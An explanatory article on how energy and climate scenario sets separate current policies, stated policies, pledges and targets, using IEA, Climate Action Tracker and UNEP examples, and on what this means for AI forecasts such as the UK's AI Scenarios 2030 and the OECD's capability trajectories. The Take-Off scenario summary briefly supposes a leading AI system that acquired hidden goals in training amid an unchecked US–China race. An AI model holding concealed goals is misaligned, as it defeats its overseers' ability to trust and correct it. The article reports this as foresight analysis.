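# Scenario sets that separate current policies, stated commitments and targets, and their use in AI forecasts for policymakers

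## What is a scenario set with separate policy baselines?

A scenario set is a group of detailed accounts of the future that an organisation publishes together. The accounts start from the same facts but differ in a few stated assumptions. In a set with separate policy baselines, they differ in what governments are assumed to do. In one account, governments keep to the laws already in force. In another, they also carry out measures they have formally proposed. In a third, they reach a goal, such as a limit on global warming, by whatever means that requires. A policy baseline is the set of laws, plans or pledges that governments are assumed to carry out. Energy and climate analysts have used this method longest, so most of what is known about its strengths and failings comes from their work.

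### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability. A projection is a number that a model produces from a set of assumptions, and its publisher need not think those assumptions likely. A scenario combines a set of assumptions, the projections that follow from them and an account of how the assumptions lead to the projections, without claiming that any of it will come true.

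"Solar panels will probably generate more electricity than coal by 2035" is a forecast. "Solar output reaches 9,381 terawatt-hours in 2035 if governments carry out the policies they have announced" is a projection. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* took this projection from the latest *World Energy Outlook*, the yearly scenario report of the International Energy Agency (IEA). If coal is still ahead in 2035, that counts against the forecast, but it counts against the projection only if governments carried out those policies.

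The IEA is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with more than 30 member countries. It was founded in 1974, after an embargo by major producers had pushed oil prices to historic levels. According to Pielke's *Watch Those Assumptions!* (2026), its first task was to secure oil supplies. It now covers the whole energy system, including climate change. It has published the *Outlook* every year since 1998, and according to the IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), the report has never presented just one view of the future. All the scenarios in an edition use the same latest data on energy supply and demand, technology costs and policies, and the same assumptions about population and economic growth. They differ in policy, in their end goal if they have one, and in how easily the world overcomes technical barriers.

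### Running forward and working back

The IEA uses two types of scenario. In an exploratory scenario, the modellers set the starting conditions and see where they lead. In a normative scenario, they choose an outcome and work out how to reach it. The World Energy Outlook 2025, for example, had a normative scenario in which everyone gains access to electricity by 2035 and to clean cooking by 2040.

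Three main scenarios carry the 2026 edition, which came out on 19 November. The exploratory ones are the current-policies scenario, which counts only measures that governments had put into effect by August 2026, and the stated-policies scenario, which adds measures that are firmly developed but not yet in force. (Deciding which measures pass that test takes a good deal of judgement.) The normative one is the net-zero scenario, in which the world cuts its energy-related carbon dioxide emissions to net zero by 2050. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported these results from it:

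| Scenario | Warming by 2100 | Electricity's share of final energy use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies | about 2.9°C | 28% |
| Stated policies | about 2.5°C | 29% |
| Net zero by 2050 | below 1.5°C, after a peak near 1.7°C | 35% |

Sources differ slightly on the stated-policies figure. Hindustan Times and Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Erstmals wird weltweit mehr gekühlt als geheizt* both give a range of 2.5 to 2.9°C for policies now in force or announced, which agrees with Down To Earth. Evans (2026), in the Carbon Brief article *IEA*, gives "at least 2.4C". The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), published a year earlier, gives around 2.5°C for stated policies, and Evans reports that the main scenarios changed little between the two editions. According to Carbon Brief's *IEA*, an article on the 2025 report, 2.4°C was the stated-policies result in the 2024 edition. The 2.5°C figure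 therefore has better support, though a difference of 0.1°C matters when the two exploratory scenarios are only 0.4°C apart.

The net-zero row should be read differently from the other two, because it describes what success would take and is not evidence that success is likely. Pielke defines scenarios as "representations of plausible futures", so the net-zero scenario might not qualify as one. Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, compares the major energy outlooks each year. Its *Global Energy Outlook 2026* mostly left out the 1.5°C scenarios because its analysts saw no plausible path to the target in them. That is a fair choice for readers who want to know where the world is heading, but those who want to know how far present policy falls short still need the net-zero scenario for comparison, even if it is implausible.

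The IEA updates the starting point of its net zero scenario each year but keeps the 2050 target date, so each year of delay in cutting emissions adds to total emissions. The scenario's peak warming was just below 1.6°C in the 2024 edition, about 1.65°C in 2025 and about 1.7°C in 2026.

### What the comparison tells a policymaker

The policy assumption changes projected warming in 2100 by 0.4°C, which may look modest. In the same report, it also determines whether solar panels generate more electricity than coal in 2035. According to figures in Hindustan Times, the world generated 10,868 terawatt-hours from coal and 2,723 from solar panels in 2025. Under stated policies, solar passes coal by 2035, with 9,381 terawatt-hours against 9,117, while under current policies coal stays ahead, with 9,949 against 8,347. Someone deciding whether to finance a coal plant would want to know which scenario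 to plan for, and someone writing energy law would want to know that the law may determine which one occurs.

The two scenarios also differ in their assumptions about technology, with the IEA taking a more cautious view of new technology under current policies. *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, the IEA's summary of the 2025 edition, describes the barriers to new technologies as lower under stated policies. The IEA therefore warns against reading the current-policies scenario as "business as usual", because where new technologies are already spreading fast, business as usual would mean that they continue to do so. Since part of the gap between solar and coal reflects a view about technology, the two numbers don't isolate the effect of the extra laws.

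Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate policies and pledges, publishes a second set with policy baselines. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published in November, has four scenarios, one more than the IEA's set. It projects warming by 2100 of 2.7°C under current policies, 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035, 2.1°C if they also meet their binding long-term targets, and 1.9°C if they meet every target they have announced.

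Including pledges in the set lets a reader split the distance to the goal into two gaps. The implementation gap is the difference in outcome between the policies in force and the pledges. The ambition gap is the difference between the pledges and the target, which would remain even if every government kept its pledges. If analysts count every announced target, the Tracker's figures give an implementation gap of 0.8°C and an ambition gap of 0.4°C to the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit. If they count only the binding long-term targets, each gap is 0.6°C. Governments need laws and budgets to close the implementation gap and new pledges to close the ambition gap, so it matters a good deal which pledges analysts count. The IEA also used to publish an announced-pledges scenario, but left it out in 2025 because many countries had not yet updated their targets.

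The Tracker also gives a range around each figure. The range is 2.2 to 3.4°C under current policies and 1.5 to 2.4°C under the most optimistic assumption, so the two overlap. The amount of warming would be uncertain even if we knew exactly what governments would do.

### Why one forecast is not enough

Probability theory has a standard way to write down the relation between a forecast and a scenario set:

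P(outcome) = Σ P(outcome | policy) × P(policy)

Σ means "add up over all the policies governments might follow". P(outcome | policy) is the chance of the outcome if governments follow a given policy, and P(policy) is the chance that they follow it. The policies must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. A forecaster who gives one number reports the left-hand side. A scenario set gives P(outcome | policy), or a single best estimate in its place, and usually leaves out P(policy).

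A single probability can hide how much an outcome depends on policy. Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, both put the chance that solar overtakes coal by 2035 at 50%. Anna thinks the chance is 90% if governments carry out their stated policies and 10% if they stop at the laws in force. She considers the two equally likely, so her overall forecast is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Ben thinks the chance is 50% whatever governments do. They disagree about whether policy matters, but a minister who hears only "50%" from each will think they agree. She needs to know which of them is right before she puts any effort into the law, and she can't find that out from the single number.

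Leaving out P(policy) suits some readers better than others. A government weighing a policy has little reason to ask an outside forecaster how likely it is to adopt that policy, since it will make the decision itself. An investor, or a small country affected by larger countries' decisions, needs P(policy) badly. The IEA declines to provide it. Fatih Birol, the agency's head, said the 2025 edition attached no probabilities to its scenarios: "We just put the scenarios on the table" (The Irish Times, *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change*, 2025). At the 2026 launch, he repeated that none of the scenarios was a forecast (reported in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *ΙΕΑ*, 2026).

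There is also a technical reason for his reticence, which is that the published scenarios do not cover every possibility. Governments can repeal laws as well as add them, and some will carry out their plans while others drop them. Evans points out that the current-policies scenario in effect assumes that governments all over the world abandon their stated plans, and the chance of exactly that is tiny. To assign credible probabilities to policy, the agency would first have to define ranges of policy around its scenarios.

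When a scenario set gives no weights, readers tend to supply their own. The energy columnist Bousso (2025), in *IEA’s bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump*, treated current policies as the "base scenario" of the 2025 edition. A year later, Süddeutsche Zeitung wrote that readers should expect 2.5 to 2.9°C of warming unless governments change course. Each end of that range comes from a different exploratory scenario.

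Another difficulty is that P(outcome | policy), read strictly, is the chance of the outcome in worlds where governments adopt the policy, and their reasons for adopting it may also affect the outcome. A fuel crisis may make petrol expensive and also lead a country to subsidise electric cars, so sales of electric cars would rise even if the subsidy did nothing. The minister wants to know the effect of the policy with everything else the same. Modellers can come closer to that than a forecaster who watches events, because they add the policy themselves and keep the same background assumptions. This works only to the extent that policy is the one thing they change, so the IEA's extra assumption about technology is a real weakness for this purpose.

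### Why this matters for artificial intelligence

Forecasts about AI often use three terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An AI capability is something a system can do, such as writing working software or finding flaws in existing software. Researchers usually measure it by the difficulty of the tasks the system completes and how reliably it completes them. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field.

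A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, if it does, is partly a forecast of government policy. The date depends on engineering and on whether states restrict the sale of advanced chips, permit very large data centres, demand safety tests before release or hold developers liable for harm. What happens afterwards depends on such rules even more. Two people who give different dates may disagree about the technology, or only about politics. Some AI scenario sets vary the technology and others vary the rules, so readers have to check which before comparing their results.

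Energy forecasters can start from a large body of law, much of it decades old, that includes building codes, fuel taxes, appliance standards and power market rules. The corresponding rules for frontier AI are mostly recent or still in draft. P(policy) is therefore spread over many more possibilities for AI, and a forecaster who folds it into one number without saying so hides a lot of uncertainty about policy.

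The people who write those rules also read the forecasts. Suppose a respected group puts the chance of a serious AI accident within five years at 40%, and alarmed legislators pass strict testing laws that cut the chance to 10%. The forecast was sound when the group made it, but it soon became wrong because people believed it. A forecast can also increase the risk it describes. If it shows a rival country about to pull ahead, it may persuade a government to loosen its rules, which would speed up the race. In the notation above, P(policy) depends on the published forecast, so a forecaster who wants to be right has to find a number that will still be correct after everyone has reacted to it.

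A conditional statement is less exposed to this problem. "If governments require no tests, the chance of an accident is 40%" can remain true after legislators have read it and required tests. It could still become false, because AI companies and their investors also read forecasts and may change what they build under any given set of rules.

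## How does a forecaster decide which policies count?

A government can mention a measure in a speech, write it into a strategy, table it as a bill, pass it, and let it lapse ten years later. Anyone who builds a scenario on "government policy" has to say at which of these stages a measure begins to count, and when it stops. The IEA publishes its rules for this every year. Its projected emissions for 2050 are about a fifth lower under a looser reading of policy than under the strictest one.

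### What all the scenarios share

The modellers begin with assumptions that are the same in every scenario. The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model Documentation* (2025), the manual for the model behind the *Outlook*, lists those used in the 2025 edition. Population follows the United Nations' middle projection, rising from 8.1 billion in 2024 to about 9.6 billion in 2050. Economic growth averages 2.6% a year, so the world economy nearly doubles by 2050. The growth figures up to 2030 come from the International Monetary Fund. For later years, the IEA combines a commercial forecaster's figures with the Solow model, a standard account of how output grows with labour, capital and productivity.

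Energy policy can raise or lower economic growth, as the IEA acknowledges, but it assumes the same growth in every scenario so that readers can compare energy choices on the same economic basis. Readers therefore can't use the scenarios to learn whether a policy makes a country richer or poorer.

The scenarios in the 2026 edition share a more fragile assumption. A conflict in the Middle East that year curbed shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. According to the IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026), every scenario has Gulf exports recovering at the start of 2027 and ships passing freely through the strait by the end of that year. If that assumption is wrong, comparing the scenarios wouldn't reveal the error, because they all share it. The agency therefore ran a separate Low Hormuz Case, which examines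 whether the world could manage without energy shipments through the strait. This case varies an event that no single government's policy decides.

The model calculates fuel prices for each scenario instead of taking them as a shared input. It starts with a trial price, calculates supply and demand, raises the price if supply falls short, and repeats until the two match. Stronger climate policy cuts demand and so lowers the price. In the 2025 run, a barrel of oil in 2050 cost $106 under current policies, $76 under stated policies and $25 in the net-zero scenario, compared with $79 in 2024. These price differences result from the scenarios' other assumptions, so they belong in any comparison of the scenarios.

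### The cut-off date

The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025) describes a database of more than 5,000 policy records covering 85 countries, which governments can review from time to time. The scenarios draw on this database, and the stated policies scenario includes every policy counted in the current policies scenario, plus further measures.

The IEA counts a measure under current policies only if it is in legislation or regulation on the cut-off date, which was August 2026 for the latest edition. It also reads the law conservatively, so when a policy aims for a range of outcomes, the IEA assumes the country reaches the lower end. For example, a law that aims for renewables to supply 40 to 50% of electricity would count as 40%.

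The Hormuz crisis began at the end of February 2026, about six months before the cut-off date for including policies. Few governments can legislate that fast, so the current-policies scenario leaves out many of their responses. It does include some changes that had already shown up in the data: more people were buying electric cars and rooftop solar panels, and some countries had relaxed limits on running coal plants.

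The stated-policies scenario includes more of the policy reaction, including new plans for renewable and clean electricity in Indonesia, Korea and Thailand, support for electric transport in the European Union and Indonesia, support for energy efficiency in Canada, China and Türkiye, and measures to increase biofuel use in Brazil.

The IEA also made an Additional Response Case for larger changes that ministers had hinted at in speeches but nobody had yet written into a plan. In this case, governments turn the hints into proposals and carry them out. Down To Earth's *COP31* reports that in 2035, sales of electric vehicles in energy-importing regions are about 10% higher in this case than under stated policies, and sales of heat pumps 50% higher. World oil demand that year is 97 million barrels a day, compared with just over 101 million under stated policies, according to Khaleej Times' *Energy-security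 response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026).

A speech is weak evidence of what a government will do, so the Additional Response Case is a less reliable guide to future policy than the stated-policies scenario. It is more useful for measuring what the cut-off rule leaves out. If governments follow through on what they have been saying since the crisis began, the policies excluded by the rule would change world oil demand in 2035 by about 4%.

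### When a policy runs out

Many laws set a target for a particular year and nothing after it. A scenario that runs to 2050 needs an assumption about the later years, and the current-policies and stated-policies scenarios use different ones.

The IEA gives the example of Japanese cars. Japan's efficiency standards are meant to cut the fuel use of new cars from 5 litres per 100 kilometres in 2016 to around 4 litres in 2030. Japan meets the standard in both scenarios. After 2030, new cars stay at around 4 litres under current policies, but under stated policies they keep improving and reach around 3 litres in 2050.

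Under the rule for stated policies, a policy with an end date continues at a similar pace after that date. The Japanese numbers are consistent with this. A fall from 5 litres to 4 over 14 years is about 1.6% a year, and one from 4 litres to 3 over 20 years is about 1.4%.

Both scenarios depend on an assumption about future regulation. The current policies scenario in effect assumes that Japan's regulators stop tightening the standard in 2030, while the stated policies scenario assumes that they continue for another two decades, whether or not any government has proposed it. The name "stated policies" is a little misleading here, since much of what happens in the 2040s depends on measures that nobody has stated. The IEA's assumption that governments will carry on as they have may well be a better guess than assuming they stop, but it is a guess about politics that goes beyond what any document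 contains.

The rule is also easier to apply to standards than to subsidies. A standard can stay in force at its last value. With a subsidy, "no further action" could mean that the payments continue at the old rate or that they end. In 2025 the IEA wrote that under current policies such measures continue after their end date but do not become stricter. The 2026 definition refers only to no further action once they expire, which leaves more room for the payments to stop.

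Carbon prices show how far the rules can pull the scenarios apart. A carbon price is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, usually through a tax or a market in permits. For power stations in Japan and the European Union, the IEA's 2025 model used these prices, in 2024 dollars per tonne:

| Scenario | Japan, 2035 | Japan, 2050 | EU, 2035 | EU, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 2 | 2 | 87 | 87 |
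| Stated policies | 39 | 105 | 89 | 174 |
| Announced pledges | 160 | 200 | 160 | 200 |
| Net zero by 2050 | 180 | 250 | 180 | 250 |

In Japan, carbon prices in the two exploratory scenarios are already far apart in 2035, because current policies include only carbon-pricing schemes already in force, while stated policies add schemes and reforms that governments have scheduled. In the European Union, where the carbon price is already high, the two scenarios have almost equal prices in 2035, but by 2050 the stated-policies price is twice the current-policies price. How a forecaster treats later years can therefore matter as much as which laws the forecaster includes.

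### Checking whether a plan is credible

Stated policies include official strategies, development plans, and bills that a government has introduced but not passed. A plan for the power sector might set the share of electricity that each source should supply by a certain year. Many developing countries set out their energy goals in these broader plans, so a scenario that counted only legislation would miss much of what they intend.

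IEA analysts judge whether a plan will work, and when, based on the market, the infrastructure and the available finance. Suppose a country plans to build 50 gigawatts of solar power by 2030, but its grid can connect only 30 gigawatts by then and its state utility is close to bankruptcy. The analysts might include 30 gigawatts by 2030 and the rest several years later. They treat a country's nationally determined contribution, its official climate pledge under the Paris Agreement, the same way, and include only what they think the country's policies and circumstances support.

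This rule requires more judgement than any of the others. Two careful analysts could agree on every fact about that utility and still disagree about whether the government will rescue it. A reader who thinks the IEA is too optimistic about India, for example, or too pessimistic about Brazil may disagree only with a few such judgements and with nothing else in the model.

Governments also plan to weaken some policies, for example by loosening efficiency standards or withdrawing support for a technology, and the IEA's stated-policies scenario includes these plans too. Read strictly, the current-policies scenario excludes plans to deregulate along with all the others. The definitions therefore don't guarantee that emissions will be lower under stated policies than under current policies. They are lower in recent editions because the announced plans, on balance, reduce emissions and because the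 IEA assumes faster technological change in the stated-policies scenario.

### Taking pledges at face value

In the announced-pledges scenario, the IEA assumes that every country meets its climate targets in full and on time, including long-term promises to reach net zero. It does not apply the credibility check or require that any law support the targets. The 2024 edition, the last to include the scenario, counted commitments that governments and industries had made by the end of August that year.

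A forecaster who assumes that a country will keep its pledge must still interpret the pledge. A country that pledges net-zero greenhouse gas emissions across its whole economy can keep emitting from power stations and factories if its forests absorb an equal amount, and it may not specify how much it will rely on forests. The IEA fills in such details from studies by national bodies of how their countries could keep their pledges. For a country with no net-zero pledge, the IEA uses the same policies as in the stated-policies scenario.

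The announced-pledges scenario also shares the stated-policies scenario's non-policy assumptions, including population and growth, so the gap between them is a fairly clean measure of how much would change if governments kept their pledges. Both of the last two editions omit the announced-pledges scenario. The IEA left it out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on announcements and pledges connected with the energy crisis, through the Additional Response Case. It examines the latest nationally determined contributions in a separate chapter.

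### Working backwards from net zero

The net-zero scenario can include policies that no government has proposed, because its modellers choose the outcome first. The energy sector's carbon dioxide emissions must fall to net zero by 2050, without offsets from forests or other sectors, and warming must be back below 1.5°C by 2100 with a probability of at least 50%. The modellers then look for a path from today's energy system to that outcome, and the scenario's policies are milestones along the way.

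The IEA models only technologies that have reached at least the stage of a sizeable prototype, and it does not try to anticipate breakthroughs such as nuclear fusion. Besides cost, it considers shortages of capital, public opposition and the speed at which industries can expand. It also relies on many technologies so that the failure of one does less damage. Even so, the scenario depends on removing carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale, which nobody has yet shown to be possible.

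Working backwards sometimes forces the modellers to invent a policy. As the world gives up oil, its price collapses, and cheap petrol would encourage more driving. To prevent this, the IEA adds a carbon tax, in the form of higher fuel duty, wherever needed to keep pump prices at least as high as in the stated-policies scenario. It does the same in the announced-pledges scenario.

The result is a list of requirements for meeting the target. In the 2026 version, according to Down To Earth, demand for oil and gas falls by around 4% a year over the next decade and by 7% a year after that. Annual investment in electrification averages around $800 billion by 2035, nearly three times its average over the previous five years. *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite*, an article on the French energy news site Révolution Énergétique, reports that solar output rises to almost 32,000 terawatt-hours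 in 2050, about twelve times its 2025 level. A finance minister can compare these numbers with the budget to see how large the task is, but they don't measure the odds that anyone will attempt it.

### Why current policies are not business as usual

The IEA warns against reading its current policies scenario as "business as usual" because the scenario assumes that cheap new technologies will spread more slowly, even where they are now spreading fast with the help of existing laws. The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025) attributes this slowdown to weak infrastructure, the cost of connecting new sources to the grid, a shortage of finance or capable institutions, and the absence of continued policy support.

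Electric cars show how much this assumption can slow projected change. Bousso notes that their share of new car sales worldwide rose from 5% in 2020 to 25% in 2025. In the current-policies scenario of the 2025 edition, the share reaches 90% in China and the European Union by 2035 but stays at around 15% in other countries, such as the United States and India. Road transport accounts for around 45% of world oil use, so the low share assumed in those other countries is a major reason oil demand in that scenario climbs to 113 million barrels a day by mid-century, about 13% more than in 2024.

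Bousso finds this hard to believe. Electric cars are getting cheaper and better, and he doubts that American drivers will stay with an outdated technology. He also sees a tension within the scenario. If the world is to burn more petrol and diesel until 2050, companies must build new refineries. They will do so only if oil prices rise and stay high, and high prices would make electric cars more attractive.

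The model does account for prices. Under current policies, slightly higher prices lead people to drive less. The IEA also warns readers not to take the scenario's high energy use as a sign that people are better supplied, because much of the extra energy is wasted in less efficient buildings and machines. Bousso's objection is therefore to the barriers, which the IEA sets high enough to outweigh the effect of prices. Some evidence supports the IEA. Bousso accepts that electric car sales in the United States slowed in 2025, partly because the government ended subsidies. But a slowdown in one country after it ended subsidies is weak evidence that the share of electric cars will stay flat across much of the world for a decade.

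The IEA dropped the current-policies scenario in 2020 and brought it back in 2025. It says the earlier versions were based on the same cautious view of technology.

### What the gap between two scenarios measures

The obvious use of such a set is to subtract one scenario's results from another's. Révolution Énergétique reports that, in the 2026 edition, energy-related emissions in 2050 are about 38 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide a year under current policies and 30 gigatonnes under stated policies. They are zero by design in the net-zero scenario. The site describes emissions under current policies as flat, which fits the 38 gigatonnes that the IEA's *Context and scenario design* gives for 2024.

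The gap between current policies and the target is therefore 38 gigatonnes a year. Stated policies would close 38 − 30 = 8 gigatonnes of it, or 21%. Closing the other 30 gigatonnes, or 79%, would require more than the IEA counts as stated policy.

It is tempting to conclude that governments would save 8 gigatonnes a year by carrying out their plans. That would be right if policy were the only difference between the two scenarios. But the IEA also lets new technology spread faster under stated policies, so the 8 gigatonnes contain two effects. Write E(policy, technology) for emissions in 2050 under a given set of policies and a given view of technology. Then

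E(current, slow) − E(stated, fast) = [E(current, slow) − E(stated, slow)] + [E(stated, slow) − E(stated, fast)]

The left-hand side is the published gap, 38 − 30 = 8. The first bracket on the right is the effect of the extra policies when technology spreads slowly. The second is the effect of faster technology once those policies are in place. Separating the two effects requires E(stated, slow), a scenario that combines the stated policies with the cautious view of technology, which the IEA's set does not include.

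If someone ran it and got 35 gigatonnes, policy would account for 3 gigatonnes and technology for 5. If the result were 31, policy would account for 7 and technology for 1. As long as neither change raises emissions, the policy effect could be anywhere from 0 to 8 gigatonnes, and the published figures cannot narrow that range.

Speeding up technology first and adding the policies afterwards, using E(current, fast), may give a different split because the two effects interact. For example, a subsidy for electric cars achieves more where chargers are easy to install than where the grid is full. Analysts who want a single number for the policy effect often calculate it in both orders and take the average, but this requires all four combinations, and the IEA's set has two.

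One can reasonably defend changing policy and technology assumptions together, because policy is one of the causes of technological change. When governments support solar panels, manufacturers make more of them and learn to make them more cheaply, and the IEA uses this kind of learning curve for many of its costs. It also lists the absence of continued policy support among the barriers that slow technology under current policies. Part of the technology effect is therefore an indirect effect of policy, and changing the law while holding technology fixed would leave it out. The rest reflects a general caution about how quickly new technologies catch on, which has little to do with whether a particular bill passes, and readers can't tell how large that part is.

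The agency's descriptions leave the size of the distortion unclear. According to the 2025 manual, the stated policies scenario allows for a "slightly more rapid" introduction of new technology, which would make the distortion small. The 2026 definition omits "slightly". Bousso's figures for electric cars suggest a larger distortion, although they also reflect some differences in policy.

Emissions in a single year are also only a rough guide to warming, which depends on the total emitted over time. If emissions fell in a straight line from 38 gigatonnes in 2025 to 30 in 2050, the world would emit about 100 gigatonnes less than if they stayed flat, which is less than three years of emissions at today's rate. If they fell in a straight line to zero by 2050, the world would emit 475 gigatonnes less.

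### Other ways of sorting policies

The 30 gigatonnes between stated policies and net zero also need to be split at the level emissions would reach if governments kept their pledges. The part between that level and net zero is the ambition gap, and the rest belongs to the implementation gap, which is measured from policies in force. The IEA's last two editions have no announced-pledges scenario, so they can't be used to make this split. Two other organisations that track climate policy do make it, each using its own method to decide which pledges to believe.

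Climate Action Tracker sorts pledges by date and by whether they are binding, so the differences between its four scenarios show how much each additional kind of pledge lowers projected warming. In its November 2026 figures, the targets for 2030 and 2035 lower projected warming by only 0.1°C, while the binding long-term targets lower it by another 0.5°C. Most of the projected benefit therefore comes from the pledges with the latest deadlines, and most of today's ministers will have left office by then.

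The UN Environment Programme's yearly *Emissions Gap Report* also compares policies in force with pledges and with paths that would meet the temperature goals. A poorer country may promise one cut whatever happens and a deeper one if richer countries provide finance or technology, and the report counts these unconditional and conditional pledges separately. The distinction affects who has to act, because a country is mostly responsible for missing its unconditional target but may miss a conditional one because the money never came. The report measures its gaps in tonnes of all greenhouse gases, so its figures can't be compared directly with the IEA's, which cover carbon dioxide from energy.

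Resources for the Future compares scenarios built by other organisations, so it cannot choose which policies each one counts. It sorts the scenarios into three groups. Reference scenarios assume little or no new policy. Evolving-policies scenarios assume that policy and technology will develop roughly as they have been, or as the modellers expect. Ambitious-climate scenarios start from a climate target. The evolving-policies group combines assumptions about policy and technology, much as the IEA's stated-policies scenario does.

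The institute standardises the outlooks' data so that an oil company's figures and a government agency's can appear on the same chart, but it cannot standardise their assumptions. Two scenarios in the same group may use different growth rates, cut-off dates and projections of how quickly batteries will get cheaper. If a reader subtracts one organisation's evolving-policies scenario from another's reference scenario, the result includes every disagreement between the two teams of modellers as well as any effect of the policies.

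## Which AI scenario sets vary the technology and hold policy fixed?

Energy forecasters vary policies between scenarios and keep most other assumptions the same, while official AI forecasters mostly do the reverse. The AI scenarios differ in how fast the technology improves, how widely people use it or who controls it, and the forecasters try not to vary government policy. The British government, the OECD, a Brussels think tank and the IEA have all published such sets. None of the four holds policy fixed as strictly as the *World Energy Outlook* holds population fixed, because government decisions affect many of the things that vary.

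### Britain's scenarios for 2030

The most detailed set comes from the office that advises British ministers on science. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which came out in June, starts with six "critical uncertainties", meaning factors that will do much to shape the future of AI and are hard to predict:

- Capability: what the most advanced systems can do.
- Distribution and model access: how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and how easily everyone else can use their systems.
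- Security: whether AI systems do what their operators intend, and how much harm malicious users cause with them.
- Adoption: how widely people use AI and how much they let it do unsupervised.
- Labour displacement: whether AI mostly helps workers or replaces them.
- Global cooperation: how far countries agree on rules for AI or come into conflict over it.

The office scores each factor from 1 to 5, where 1 is the lowest outcome it considers plausible for 2030 and 5 is the highest. A score of 1 for capability therefore still means systems well ahead of those of mid-2026.

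Capability follows one of three trajectories. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. If progress continues at its recent pace, AI matches most people at most of these tasks. If it takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The office then combines the trajectories with the other five factors to get five scenarios. These are the scores in the scenario texts (the charts differ slightly in places):

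| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI progress fades after 2028, firms give AI little autonomy and few people lose their jobs. AI is equally capable in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best proprietary ones, and both businesses and criminals adopt them cheaply. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people still direct and check most of the work, and unemployment stays stable. AI is just as capable in Transformation Economy, but two American companies dominate the market, employers replace staff in large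 numbers and British unemployment rises to recession levels. In Take-Off, AI automates AI research and improves very quickly. The leading system has acquired hidden goals in training, and the United States and China are competing too intensely to deal with the warning signs.

The set varies much more than technology. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy describe equally capable machines, so all the differences between them come from what companies, workers and states do.

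The scenarios deliberately exclude any intervention by the UK government. An annex also assumes, more broadly, that regulation, redistribution and public backlash have not prevented the events described. Unlike a current-policies scenario, this specifies what policy has not prevented but not which policies are in place, with no cut-off date or list of laws.

The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is, and it says the scenarios are not mutually exclusive. The future may mix several of them or move from one to another. As with the IEA's set, readers would have to redefine the scenarios before assigning probabilities.

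### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science first used the method in 2023, when it drew up a set of scenarios for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which it did not release until April 2025, drew on more than 70 experts. The set used five uncertainties, because labour displacement was still counted as part of adoption. Each uncertainty had two extreme outcomes, giving 32 possible combinations.

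The team used morphological analysis to discard incoherent combinations, testing each outcome against every other. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so there are 40 compatibility questions. If the analysts decide that AI of low capability would never spread through the whole economy, they rule out eight futures at once, because the other three uncertainties can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. A few such judgements can therefore largely determine which futures remain. The team removed 19 combinations this way, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose the five they found most diverse and informative.

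The experts voted for variety, so the five scenarios aren't a sample of likely futures. If two of them have high unemployment, that doesn't mean its probability is 40%.

For the 2026 edition, the office kept the general framework and rewrote the scenarios. Four are reworked versions of older ones, and some scores changed considerably. Take-Off, for example, scores 1 for security, while its predecessor, "AI on a Knife Edge", scored 4. Six factors with five possible scores each now give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so choosing five as scenarios depends heavily on judgement.

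Some of that judgement is about policy. The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely adopted. The office accepts that adoption of very capable AI could stay low if legal, regulatory or cultural barriers persist. None of the five scenarios covers that outcome, which is roughly what a strict regulator would aim for.

### The OECD's four speeds of progress

A scenario set from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, focuses much more on the technology. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It rates AI on nine human abilities, from language to physical manipulation. It also estimates the length of the tasks AI could complete more than half of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need.

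For software, this length has doubled about every seven months. The four paths differ in what happens to the doubling time:

| Path | Assumption | Length of software task in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Length levels off at double the 2025 figure | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days |
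| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the one before | More than a month |

From a starting doubling time of seven months, the next two doublings would take about 9.1 and 11.8 months if progress slowed, or 6.3 and 5.7 months if it accelerated. Within five years, such small changes in the rate would lead to very different AI systems.

The paper's evidence stops in October 2025, and its lowest path, in which progress stalls at four hours, is already out of date. The OECD published the paper in February 2026, and for that month the Government Office for Science cites a figure of 12 hours from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the lowest path assumes.

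Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios. The experts they interviewed mostly expected something like the slowing or continuing path, but they had little confidence in their predictions, and all of them found a wide range of outcomes plausible.

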